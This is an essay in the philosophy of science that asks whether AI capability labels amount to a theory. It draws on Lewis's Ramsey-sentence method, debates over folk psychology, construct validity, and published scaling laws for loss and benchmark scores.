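This might not work for every pair of models. Esfeld and colleagues assume that a difference in mechanism will show up in the terms of the higher-level theory. Harding and Sharadin allow that two abilities might produce the same outputs under all conditions. A tester who could tell them apart only by inspecting the parameters would again need hybrid terms like Kim's.

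The proposal is also meant to preserve laws that a theory already has. Dividing a capability label can make its parts more projectible than the whole, but it cannot create laws. A tester who has separated the models that memorise multiplication answers from those that calculate them still has to find out whether the models in either group have anything else in common.

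## What makes a vocabulary a theory

Many philosophers have concluded that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the network of laws in which it occurs. On this view, a vocabulary belongs to a theory if laws connect its terms with one another and with things people can observe. For example, nobody could point to an electron, so physicists explained the word by describing what electrons do, such as carrying a certain charge and curving in a magnetic field. But "hydrogen" and "wavelength" had clear meanings before Balmer found a law that contained them. Capability labels might be like "hydrogen", with meanings that owe little to any law about them. If they are more like "electron", they have a definite meaning only if laws give them one.

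### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how a set of laws can define its own terms. In his example, a detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before, but they learn from the story what the names mean. X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If the guests find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

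A scientific theory can introduce terms in the same way. Here is an invented theory of three capability labels, which ignores chance for simplicity:

1. A model's reasoning determines how many logic puzzles it solves, and more reasoning means more puzzles solved.
2. Its working memory determines how long a list it can repeat backwards, and more working memory means a longer list.
3. Its coding ability determines how many software bugs it fixes, and more coding ability means more bugs fixed.
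4. Its reasoning and working memory together determine its coding ability, and more of either, with the other unchanged, means more coding ability.

Suppose models D and E solve the same number of logic puzzles, but E can reverse longer lists. Then they have equal reasoning (law 1), and E has more working memory (law 2). So E has more coding ability (law 4) and fixes more bugs (law 3). The theory therefore predicts that, of two models with equal puzzle scores, the one that reverses longer lists will fix more bugs. Anyone can check this prediction without using the labels.

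Lewis now replaces each new term with a variable and puts "there are" at the front. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If T[r, m, c] stands for the four laws, with r, m and c for the three labels, the Ramsey sentence is

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

In words, there are three properties x, y and z such that x determines how many logic puzzles a model solves, y determines how long a list it can reverse, z determines how many bugs it fixes, and x and y together determine z. An increase in any of these properties always increases whatever it determines.

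The prediction about D and E still follows by the same steps without the labels. Lewis points out that a theory and its Ramsey sentence always have the same consequences in the vocabulary that people already understood. Giving the three properties arbitrary names would not change what the theory predicts. If the word "reasoning" leads someone to expect that a model can also follow a legal argument, that expectation comes from how people use the word about each other, and the theory would need another law to support it.

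Without law 4, the Ramsey sentence amounts to three unconnected claims: something about a model determines its puzzle score, something determines how long a list it can reverse, and something determines how many bugs it fixes. Since a trained model is a fixed function, these claims are nearly empty, and a model's score on one task gives no reason to expect any particular score on another. Capability labels are in the same position if the only laws about each label concern its own benchmark.

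Even with all four laws, the roles have to be causal. If "determines" meant only that two numbers rise together, the puzzle score could itself serve as x, the list length as y and the bug count as z, and the theory would not require any hidden property. Lewis avoids this by allowing words such as "because" in the old vocabulary, since a score does not cause itself. He also requires that only one set of things fit the roles. If a second trio of suspects fitted the detective's story equally well, "X" would name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. He does allow small errors, so a detective who gets the time of Y's visit to the attic wrong by twenty minutes may still be talking about Peacock.

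Lewis used the method to explain why he thought scientists deduce bridge laws, rather than adopting them to make science simpler, as the usual account holds. If reasoning is by definition whatever fills a certain causal role, and researchers discover that an internal property N fills that role, it follows that reasoning is N. Lewis allowed that different states might fill a role in different species, so there could be a different N for each family of models, as in Kim's local reductions. But the role must be specific enough that finding what fills it is a discovery. With law 1 alone, anything that produced the puzzle score would count as reasoning, including a stored list of answers.

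### Is everyday psychology a theory?

The closest precedent for the dispute about capability talk is the one about "folk psychology", the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and fears. Lewis suggested treating it as a theory whose laws are platitudes about the mind that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. He thought its words mean what they would have meant if somebody had invented it as a theory, though he did not think anybody had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) objects that what people commonly believe about minds is an empirical question, and that Lewis shows no sign of having investigated it. Capability labels would need the same research, because nobody can tell by reflection alone what most users take "reasoning" to imply.

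In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that folk psychology is a theory in the full sense, and probably a false one. His argument starts with how remarkably well ordinary people predict and explain one another's behaviour. Explanations presuppose laws, at least rough ones, and he gives three examples. Anyone who fears that p wants p not to be true. Anyone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. Anyone who wants p, believes that doing q would bring it about and can do q will do q, unless other desires or better plans get in the way.

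Churchland compares these laws with those of physics. "Has a mass of n kilograms" has a slot for a number, and physical laws use the arithmetical relations between numbers. "Believes that p" has a slot for a proposition, and the laws of folk psychology use the logical relations between propositions. In both cases, one short law covers an unlimited number of instances.

Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, accept that Churchland's argument is valid but reject its premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. Some philosophers say that folk psychology is normative. It describes how a rational person ought to think, so a person who reasons badly does not refute it, just as a pupil who adds badly does not refute arithmetic. Churchland replies that a law can use logic without telling anyone what to do, as the gas law uses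 multiplication. We happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, but not all of them. For example, people are usually shattered when they learn that they cannot have something they desperately want, and we do not value this reaction. His reply also applies to benchmarks. An answer key sets a standard of correctness, but whether models that meet one standard also meet another is an empirical question.

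Another objection is that the supposed laws are analytic, meaning true by definition. Perhaps a state would not be fear if the person had no wish to avoid what it was about. Churchland denies that the laws are analytic. Lewis concedes that there is "a strong odor of analyticity" about the platitudes, but he attributes it to a weaker claim that is true by definition: either there are no such states as pain, or most of our platitudes about them are true. Any single platitude could still be false.

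According to *What is Folk Psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1993), Kathleen Wilkes and other philosophers object that people use the vocabulary of folk psychology mainly for practical purposes, such as warning, promising and congratulating, and only secondarily for prediction. Churchland's side usually grants these uses but replies that the vocabulary is still a causal theory. Capability labels also have practical uses, in advertising and in choosing products. But when a company buys a model because it is "strong at coding", that use depends on a prediction that the model will do well on the company's own code.

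Stich and Ravenscroft complain that "folk psychology" has more than one meaning. In the external sense, it is the set of platitudes that people accept, or a tidier set of principles from which the platitudes follow. Such principles make claims, so they can be false. In the internal sense, it is whatever in people's heads enables them to predict and explain behaviour. That might be a store of propositions, but it might instead be a neural network whose contents nobody can translate into sentences, or a set of instructions, which can work well or badly but are neither true nor false.

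An engineer may be good at guessing which AI model can handle a job but unable to state one general claim about capabilities. She would then have a theory of capabilities at most in the internal sense. Nagel's kind of reduction derives statements from other statements, so it needs a theory in the external sense, which someone has to write down. Her skill would be good evidence that regularities exist, but they might not involve capability labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Hutto's suggestion that people often predict behaviour by simple generalizations, such as that most drivers stop at red lights, without considering what any driver believes. Similarly, the engineer may just remember which model fixed a similar bug last week.

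### Where capability talk is poorer

Capability talk resembles folk psychology in its origins and use. Nobody introduced it as a theory, and people use it to explain and predict without stating any principles. Many of its words come from descriptions of people, and readers interpret them using what they already believe about people who reason well.

Any proposition can follow "believes that", but capability labels have no place for one. "Reasoning" takes at most a degree or a subject, as in "legal reasoning", so a law about it does not automatically cover an unlimited range of contents. In this respect the labels are more like "mass", which takes a number. Numbers would serve just as well as propositions if there were a scale for reasoning and laws relating its values to those of other quantities.

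Beliefs and desires also interact. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will avoid it if she wants to stay dry and may walk onto it if she wants a swim, so neither the belief nor the desire predicts much by itself. Because they combine, a few states can yield many predictions. Law 4 gave the toy theory a little of this interaction. Descriptions of AI models more often list capabilities separately, with a score for each, and don't specify how one affects another.

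Folk psychology has also changed little over a long time, which helps to explain why people agree about what its words mean. Churchland complains that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. Capability labels have been used for language models for only a few years, and the tests used to assign them keep changing.

A richer network of laws would not guarantee a good theory. Churchland describes alchemists who attributed the shininess of metals, and their tendency to melt, to a spirit called mercury. He imagines a defender of alchemy who redefines each spirit by its causal role and then declares the theory basically sound. If capability talk acquired a full set of laws, those laws could also be false, and researchers might replace the theory instead of reducing it. Churchland thinks folk psychology has laws that are probably wrong, while the sceptic about capability talk thinks such talk has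 no laws.

### Nomological networks

In the 1950s, psychologists had to decide what justifies saying that a test measures an attribute such as anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such attributes "constructs" and held that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called an interlocking system of laws a "nomological network". The laws may be statistical, and they may relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observable quantities, or constructs to each other. A construct is scientifically admissible only if it occurs in a network where at least some of the laws involve something observable.

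They illustrate this with an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair his thinking. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Together these results support anxiety over ambition, and the near-zero correlations contribute as much as the others.

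Cronbach and Meehl did not expect psychologists to have complete networks. They called the meaning of a construct with few connections "disturbingly loose", and admitted that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown as a result. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes moving away from nomological networks and judging theories by how well they explain. A capability label that lacks a network is therefore no worse off than many psychological terms, but this does little to justify either.

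Freiesleben argues that AI benchmarks need nomological networks, and that researchers should specify the network before they write the benchmark. He would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognitive abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks such as sequence continuation. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the capabilities. An AI model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on the reasoning tasks.

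Researchers can also derive predictions from the network. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. To test both predictions, researchers would score all the models on a leaderboard for each capability. They would also check that independently built benchmarks for the same task agree, and that a score predicts the practical outcomes people use it to estimate, such as how well a model fills in tax forms. If the results fit, Freiesleben would say the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network. The expected link between reasoning and working memory is the kind of claim the toy theory lost along with law 4.

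If the results do not fit the expected pattern, either the benchmark or the network may be at fault. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is reasonable, but researchers who discarded every benchmark that broke the pattern would make the pattern impossible to refute. To prevent this, Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who revises the test or the network after a failure to collect new data and test the revised version on them.

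Revising the network has another drawback. Freiesleben prefers to begin with a human model partly because people who hear that an AI model reasons well will understand "reasons" as they would for a person. He accepts that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in language models, and that changing the network changes what the word means. So the better the network fits language models, the less "reasoning" may mean what those people take it to mean.

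Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think that this approach emphasizes the wrong things. They hold that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores, so no correlation, however large, can show that a test is valid. They also think that, although a network may give a psychological term a meaning, few such terms, if any, have a network precise enough to identify a single attribute. Lewis would say in such a case that too many things fit the role.

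Freiesleben answers that psychological networks are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on dozens of constructs, but it is easy to run another benchmark on the same AI models. He adds that language model research has shown that words can often be characterized by their relations to other words. If causes exist, they should produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. If they do not exist, a good fit still gives people some justification for describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

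The point about extra benchmarks is good, but a correlation also needs many independent cases, and models that share developers and training data are less independent than people in a psychologist's sample. The success of language models in representing words by their relations is weaker evidence, because it shows how people use "reasoning" and "memory" in writing, which may differ from how reasoning and memory are related in a model. Freiesleben's remarks about causes do not refute Borsboom's main claim, since correlations alone cannot identify the property that fills a role. This may not matter for Nagel's purposes. The gas law was a regularity among measurements before anyone knew its cause. If correlations among capability scores passed the tests for a law, a reduction could derive them, whether or not the scores were valid measures in Borsboom's sense.

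### Three meanings of "too thin"

Someone who says capability talk is too thin to be a theory could mean that it has few generalizations, that its generalizations are true by definition, or that its labels refer only to the content of tests. Only the second problem would make reduction impossible.

Vocabularies differ in how many generalizations they have. Cronbach and Meehl remark that the electron had more accepted properties than the neutrino. They were writing a year before physicists first detected neutrinos, but "neutrino" was already a respectable term in physics. The cooks' law about baking soda can be reduced without any other law of cookery. Similarly, if there turned out to be three laws about capabilities, a reduction would have to derive those three.

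Truth by definition is a more serious problem, and Lewis's method gives a way to detect it. A theory is logically equivalent to two claims taken together. One is its Ramsey sentence, which for the toy theory means that there are three properties related in the stated ways. The other is the Carnap sentence, named after Rudolf Carnap, which means that if there are such properties, then reasoning, working memory and coding ability are three such properties. (Lewis amends both sentences to require that only one trio fit.) The Carnap sentence settles how to use the labels, and no experiment could refute it. All the factual content is in the Ramsey sentence. We can therefore test whether a set of generalizations is true by definition by replacing the labels with variables and checking whether any test result would count against what is left. The toy theory passes, because E might fix fewer bugs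 than D. "Good reasoners pass reasoning tests" fails, because it becomes "there is some property such that models with it pass these tests", and the property of passing these tests fits whatever the results are.

A label may also refer only to the content of a test, as when "coding ability" means success on programming tasks of a certain kind. This can be a good label. Psychologists establish content validity by defining a class of items and sampling from it, and Cronbach and Meehl note that when a test is a sample of the work itself, the tester may not care about anything else. For example, an employer who wants bugs fixed may be satisfied with a test of bug fixing.

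Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain how little follows from such a test alone. A benchmark score measures at best how a model performs on a particular dataset and learning problem, and they express the need for something more in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. If the models have not seen the test items, and the items are numerous and properly sampled, the scores support a conclusion about further items of the same kind. ImageNet scores measure how well a model sorts photographs into predefined classes. To conclude from them that researchers have made progress on image classification in general, one also has to assume something about how other image problems relate to ImageNet.

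A label of this kind can appear in a law. A reliable relation between success on one set of tasks and success on another could be an experimental law in Nagel's sense, even if both labels described only the tasks. Such laws can widen a word's use, as they did for "temperature", and can also correct it. Cronbach and Meehl note that people first judged temperature by touch, but came to trust the thermometer over the hand because its results were more regular.

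### One-word explanations

In Molière's last play, *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a medical candidate is asked why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and his examiners are delighted. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer complained in *Surrogates for Theories* (1998) that his own field accepts similar answers. One surrogate he describes is the one-word explanation, a broad label used in place of a mechanism. His examples include "availability" and "representativeness", psychologists' terms for mental shortcuts in judging probabilities. "The model solved the puzzle because it is good at reasoning" looks like another example.

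Yet the candidate's answer, "It has a dormitive virtue," is a fair explanation of why a particular patient fell asleep after taking opium, though it is useless for explaining why opium causes sleep. If opium has a power to cause sleep, the patient probably fell asleep because of the opium and not the late hour, and other patients who take it will fall asleep too. The answer also suggests looking for something in opium that is responsible. In the early nineteenth century, the pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner looked for what he called the *principium somniferum*, the sleep-inducing principle, by testing extracts on animals, and he isolated morphine.

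Saying that a model is "good at reasoning" can explain why it solved a particular puzzle, by ruling out luck and a memorised answer, and supports the prediction that it will solve similar puzzles. The label does not explain why the model does well on reasoning tests in general.

Labels can explain more when they have a role in a wider network of laws. Lewis considers explanations such as "she left because she believed the house was on fire", which mention no law. He argues that the word "believed" implies the laws, because a state counts as a belief only if it has the causal role that the platitudes about belief describe. "The model lost track of the contract because its working memory is limited" could work in the same way. If laws connect working memory to more than the test that measures it, the explanation predicts that dividing the contract into short sections will help, and that the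 same model will lose track of a long game. "The model did badly on the contract because it is poor at contracts" predicts only that it will do badly on other contracts.

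## Scaling laws for loss and for task scores

The best-known regularities in AI research are scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate the performance of models to their size, their training data or the computation used to train them. The most thoroughly tested ones describe pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a large body of text. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. The loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%, and about 2 if it gave each one a probability of 13.5%.

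### The formula and its constants

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When neither data nor training time was in short supply, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, N:

L = (K/N)^0.076

K is a constant, and doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar formulas held for data and computation. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that the trend would have to flatten before loss reached zero.

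Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built a floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since writers often have several words to choose from. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

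Computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. For a budget ten times as large, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor. They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and comparing it with Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computation.

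For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.94. The same calculation gives 1.99 for Gopher, so Chinchilla should be the better predictor despite being smaller. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tasks, even though Chinchilla was more than four times as large as any model in the original fit.

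The constants were less secure than the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published constants fitted these points badly. One cause was rounding, and the other was that the fitting software had stopped too early, which a lead author of the original paper confirmed. The new estimate was

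L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The two sets of constants give these predictions:

| Model and constants | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, published | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, re-estimated | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, re-estimated | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

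The two sets of constants predict losses that differ by less than 2%, and both rank Chinchilla first. But they give different estimates of how much of Chinchilla's loss more data could remove, and of how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Even the new constants are uncertain. The estimate for B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

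### Testing the formula for lawhood

Every new training method or body of text requires new constants. Kaplan and colleagues say that some of theirs depend on how the text is divided into tokens and "do not have a fundamental meaning". The formula is like the spring law in this respect. Each spring has its own stiffness, which someone has to measure, but the claim that pull is proportional to stretch covers any spring and could be false. Similarly, the claim that some choice of five constants will describe any series of models trained in one way could be false, because the same five constants have to fit hundreds of runs.

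The formula also predicts well under intervention, since researchers set N and D themselves and then measure the loss. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40, with its parameter count fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and code, and again found that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate.

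There are exceptions, and most of them have conditions that people can recognise in advance. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers calibrated the formula for plentiful data that a model sees only once. A developer who repeats the same text many times knows that this condition does not hold. Another exception occurs when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for size and data, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than that. Their correction raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

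L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. In one set of training runs, the correction reduced the average error on the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but in another the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Van der Waals' law improved on the ideal gas law in a similar way.

A third condition is that developers must tune the training settings, such as how far each step of training changes the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to estimate a scaling law from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. They can also check tuning without knowing the scaling curve, so the condition doesn't make the law impossible to refute, as it would if "well tuned" meant only "close to the curve". When someone tries settings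 at random, the losses near the best possible value follow a characteristic distribution, which a tester can look for at a single model size.

How far the formula extrapolates is harder to establish. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better software for fitting the curves would remove part of this difference, but in an artificial example two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. Long forecasts can still succeed. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a page on a family of openly released models, cites a 2026 report titled "Scaling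 Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit".

The formula for loss can therefore reasonably be called an experimental law in Nagel's sense, though it holds only over a limited range and its constants vary with the training method. It has no terms for capabilities such as "reasoning" or "coding ability".

### From loss to task scores

To connect loss with capability labels, researchers need downstream scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for the score on a particular task. In the simplest kind, scores plotted against loss form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to check how often this holds, and found smooth and predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%).

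The other 28 tasks were each irregular in one of five ways. On some, scores got worse as loss improved (inverse scaling). On others, scores rose over part of the range and fell over another (nonmonotonic scaling). Some tasks improved too noisily for a forecast to be much use, and some had no visible trend. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply, which the paper calls breakthrough scaling.

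The 39% figure is easy to over-interpret because it counts only tasks that fit a straight line. Some breakthrough tasks follow an S-shaped curve, which is also regular but hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The models in the original study had at most 6.9 billion parameters and may have been too weak to show a trend on harder tasks. But the tasks included well-known benchmarks, and nobody had picked them to make scaling look bad.

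Lourie and his co-authors also found that a trend could reverse when they measured loss on different text. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. For a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on a sample of 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. Loss is a different quantity for each body of text, so a law relating it to a task score has to specify the text.

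The test procedure also affected how scores scaled. Magnusson and colleagues included ten of the tasks in a second study, with different prompts and model designs and sometimes a different number of answer choices. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first study but improved steadily in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues could explain the BoolQ result, because the models in the second study covered too narrow a range of losses.

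A model can have lower loss than another and still score lower on some tests. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of a large text collection, including one of mathematics problems. Yet Gopher scored 37% to Chinchilla's 32% on college mathematics, and also did slightly better on formal logic. The mathematics test has only 100 questions, so the five-point difference could be luck. Chinchilla scored higher on most of the other subjects, and a scaling law might hold for the average score even if none held for individual subjects.

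### When the training data stays the same

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that loss is much more informative when the models being compared learned from the same text. For more than 6,000 saved copies of models from different stages of training, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points for each training setup fell close to a smooth curve. They then changed one part of the setup at a time. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, but changing the size of the model hardly moved it. Even replacing Llama, a standard transformer, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, made little difference. So two models that learned from the same text and reached the same loss should assign similar probabilities to the correct answers.

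This fits the reversal on CoQA, which involved models trained on different text, but it does not remove the other irregularities. The claim that models with equal loss have equal scores is weaker than the claim that models with lower loss have higher scores, because the first could hold even if the score on a task rises and falls as loss decreases.

Loss on the correct answer can also improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 20%, while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 30% to 40%. Its loss has improved, but it still picks the wrong answer. In the experiments with Mamba, loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed the expected curve although accuracy never rose above chance. Anyone who equates the capability with lower loss would have to say that Mamba's scientific knowledge grew despite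 those scores.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) examined accuracy directly. On several tasks that small models can do, accuracy followed the same trend with loss for two transformer variants, so models with equal loss had similar scores. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

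Most models that people label have had further training after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this training can change task scores considerably without adding pretraining computation. Even the test settings can matter more than loss, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

### Predicting scores without a loss formula

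Some researchers leave out the intermediate step and predict scores from computation. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20, they found that accuracy, Q, followed

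−ln Q = A/C^α

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants for the benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose −ln Q starts at 4, an accuracy of 1.8%. If computation grows enough to halve −ln Q five times in a row, accuracy rises to 13.5%, 36.8%, 60.7%, 77.9% and then 88.2%. The gains are largest in the middle, although every step halves −ln Q.

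To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 5.6 points. They excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit because these results were too variable. Within a single training method, then, scores on popular benchmarks can be about as predictable as one would want for a law with exceptions. Lourie's 39% came from a different set of tasks and models, so the two findings are compatible.

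In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast task scores instead of looking for a formula. The network uses data from the first fifth of a training run, including the model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula relating loss to accuracy, even though the researchers gave the formula the true average loss at the point being forecast.

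The network did better partly because averaging the loss discards information. Two models can have the same average loss while one is much better at predicting rare words and the other at predicting common ones. But a version of the network given only past scores, and no losses, also beat the formula on nine of the ten main benchmarks. This shows that task scores have regularities of their own, though not that loss is useless, because this version had the advantage of scores from the start of each run.

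The network's success is evidence of regularities, but the network provides no statement that a reduction could derive. The same is true of an engineer who can guess which model will handle a job.

### Jumps and the choice of metric

Around 2022, researchers reported tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Jason Wei and colleagues called these "emergent abilities". If abilities appeared without warning, no law fitted to small models could predict them. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps resulted from the scoring rule.

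Their point is easy to see with an answer that is ten tokens long. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that it receives credit only if all ten tokens are right. Its expected score is then p^10:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
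| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When only completely correct answers get credit, scores barely change until the model gets about 70% of the tokens right, then rise steeply. The same models show steady progress when each correct token gets credit.

The climb is still real, because a customer who needs a correct sum gets little from a model that gets about seven digits in ten right. But the shape of the curve depends on the scoring rule, which the label "arithmetic ability" does not specify. Any law would therefore have to be about a particular measure of arithmetic.

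Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some jumps persisted even after the metric was changed. Krajewski and colleagues mention a rival explanation by Du and colleagues, that performance on a task improves only after loss falls below a threshold. If so, a score can have a real break even though loss declines smoothly.

In practice, forecasters could not extrapolate from a row of zeros. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) solved much of this problem by giving weak models help. One method shows the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden, and another shows it only the beginning. A third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The amount of help, H, can vary from none to a great deal, and accuracy rises smoothly with it, even in models that score near zero without help.

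Hints and scale were partly interchangeable. Without hints, the Delphi models' accuracy on GSM8K stayed near zero until training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. The researchers fitted one formula to both scale and the amount of help, H, then set H to zero to predict performance on the original test. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, using hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

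So at least some apparent jumps follow from trends that already exist in much smaller models. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and the study left out cases where every model scored zero on the original test. The method is therefore less useful for tasks that no one has yet solved.

### Whether these are laws about capabilities

A sceptic about capability talk can accept all of this. The most reliable formulas contain "parameters", "tokens" and "loss", so deriving these formulas from a deeper theory would reduce a science of text prediction, but it would not reduce capability labels such as "reasoning" and "theory of mind".

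Contrary to this argument, "good at predicting text" is a capability label by any ordinary standard, because predicting text is a task and loss is a rule for scoring it. The label can also be made narrower. Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on computer code separately, and a model with low loss there is good at predicting code, which is at least related to coding ability. The premise that capability talk has no laws is therefore false if capability talk includes labels as narrow as these.

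Krajewski and colleagues fitted the scaling-law constants A and α separately for each benchmark, so the constants describe scores on GSM8K or HumanEval, a set of programming problems, not "mathematical reasoning" or "coding" in general. A scaling law for mathematical reasoning would have to cover tests that nobody used in fitting it. One such law might be that independently written tests of mathematical reasoning all improve along the same curve, after adjusting for difficulty. That claim could be false, and the experiments on single benchmarks don't settle it.

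A defender of capability laws can reply that the task formulas are no worse than Gresham's law or the spring law, which also have exceptions. A law about GSM8K scores can hold for models trained on the same text, with well-tuned settings, a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and a fixed scoring rule. Such conditions are not a defect, and a tester can check all of them before seeing the score.

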